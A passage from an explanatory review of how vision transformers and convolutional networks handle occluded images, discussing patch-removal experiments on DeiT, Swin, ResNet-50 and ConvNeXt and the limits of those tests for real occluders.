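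The evidence on occlusion is less clear. With 60 to 80% of the object covered, the version with a detailed mesh estimated 41.3% of poses to within 30°, slightly less than an ordinary ResNet-50 trained for each category (43.1%). The best version with boxes reached 47.1%. Zhao and colleagues also report two different scores for NeMo under occlusion, 62.2% and 50.8%, without explaining the difference. Both are above the ordinary network's 41.6%. All these results are for pose estimation, so they don't directly measure how much a 3D model would help a classifier.

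### Why attention might cope with missing parts

The usual argument about occlusion is that attention can give hidden regions little weight and gather information from the visible ones. Suppose two of ten patches show the object and the other eight are blank. A plain average gives the two useful patches 20% of the weight. If attention scores each useful patch 4 higher than each blank one, softmax gives the useful patches 2e⁴ / (2e⁴ + 8), or about 93%. A convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image, so it can't reduce a blank area's influence in this way, although later layers can learn to suppress the responses that area causes.

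Naseer and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 by dividing ImageNet photographs into the same 14×14 grid of patches that a ViT uses and turning some of them black. With half of the patches removed at random, DeiT-S still had 70% accuracy, while ResNet-50 had 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. With 90% removed, the larger DeiT-B still had 37% accuracy. The transformers also did better than ResNet-50 when the researchers used a self-supervised ViT to find the most important patches and removed those.

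Naseer and colleagues found that when patches were removed from a photograph, the later layers of DeiT-B directed most of their attention to the patches that remained. With half the patches removed, the correlation between a network's final features for the original and altered photographs was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. They concluded that the transformers are robust because their receptive fields change with the content of the image.

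The test favors the ViT, though, because each black square fills exactly one of its patches, so the vectors of the remaining patches start out unchanged. ResNet-50's overlapping filters cross the borders of the squares and respond to thousands of artificial edges. DeiT-S was also trained with much heavier augmentation. *MixPro* (2023) shows that augmentation affects results on this test. Its new way of mixing training images made DeiT-S more accurate at every level of patch removal, with no change to the architecture.

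### ConvNeXt avoids ResNet's collapse

Ruiz and colleagues repeated the random version of the test with matched ConvNeXts and Swins. In the original study, ResNet-50 and three other classic convolutional networks lost half their accuracy when about 10% of the patches were removed and nearly all of it when about 40% were removed. The ConvNeXts kept much of their accuracy even with half the patches gone. Convolution therefore can't be the reason for ResNet-50's steep loss of accuracy, though the test doesn't show whether ConvNeXt's design or its training prevents it.

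Swin still did better, slightly when less than half the image was missing and by much more beyond that. This is better evidence that attention helps than the original comparison, because the networks in each pair have similar sizes and training recipes, and both begin with 4×4 patches that line up with the black squares.

Swin's lead is weaker evidence for the importance of global attention, because its attention spans the whole image only in the last stage, where the grid has shrunk to the size of one window. The lead could come from attention weights that adapt to the image's content, even over short distances. Testing a plain ViT matched to both networks would help show whether early global attention adds anything.

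Black squares are also much easier to ignore than real occluders. A hand or a red die has edges, texture and sometimes a label of its own, so attention has no simple cue to give those patches little weight. Vishniakov and colleagues note that networks of both families often name the object in front instead of the one behind it. When actual objects blocked the view, Swin's advantage over ConvNeXt was smaller and less consistent. Attention probably helps when most of an image is missing and the visible pieces are scattered, but the case for it is much weaker when one solid object covers part of another.
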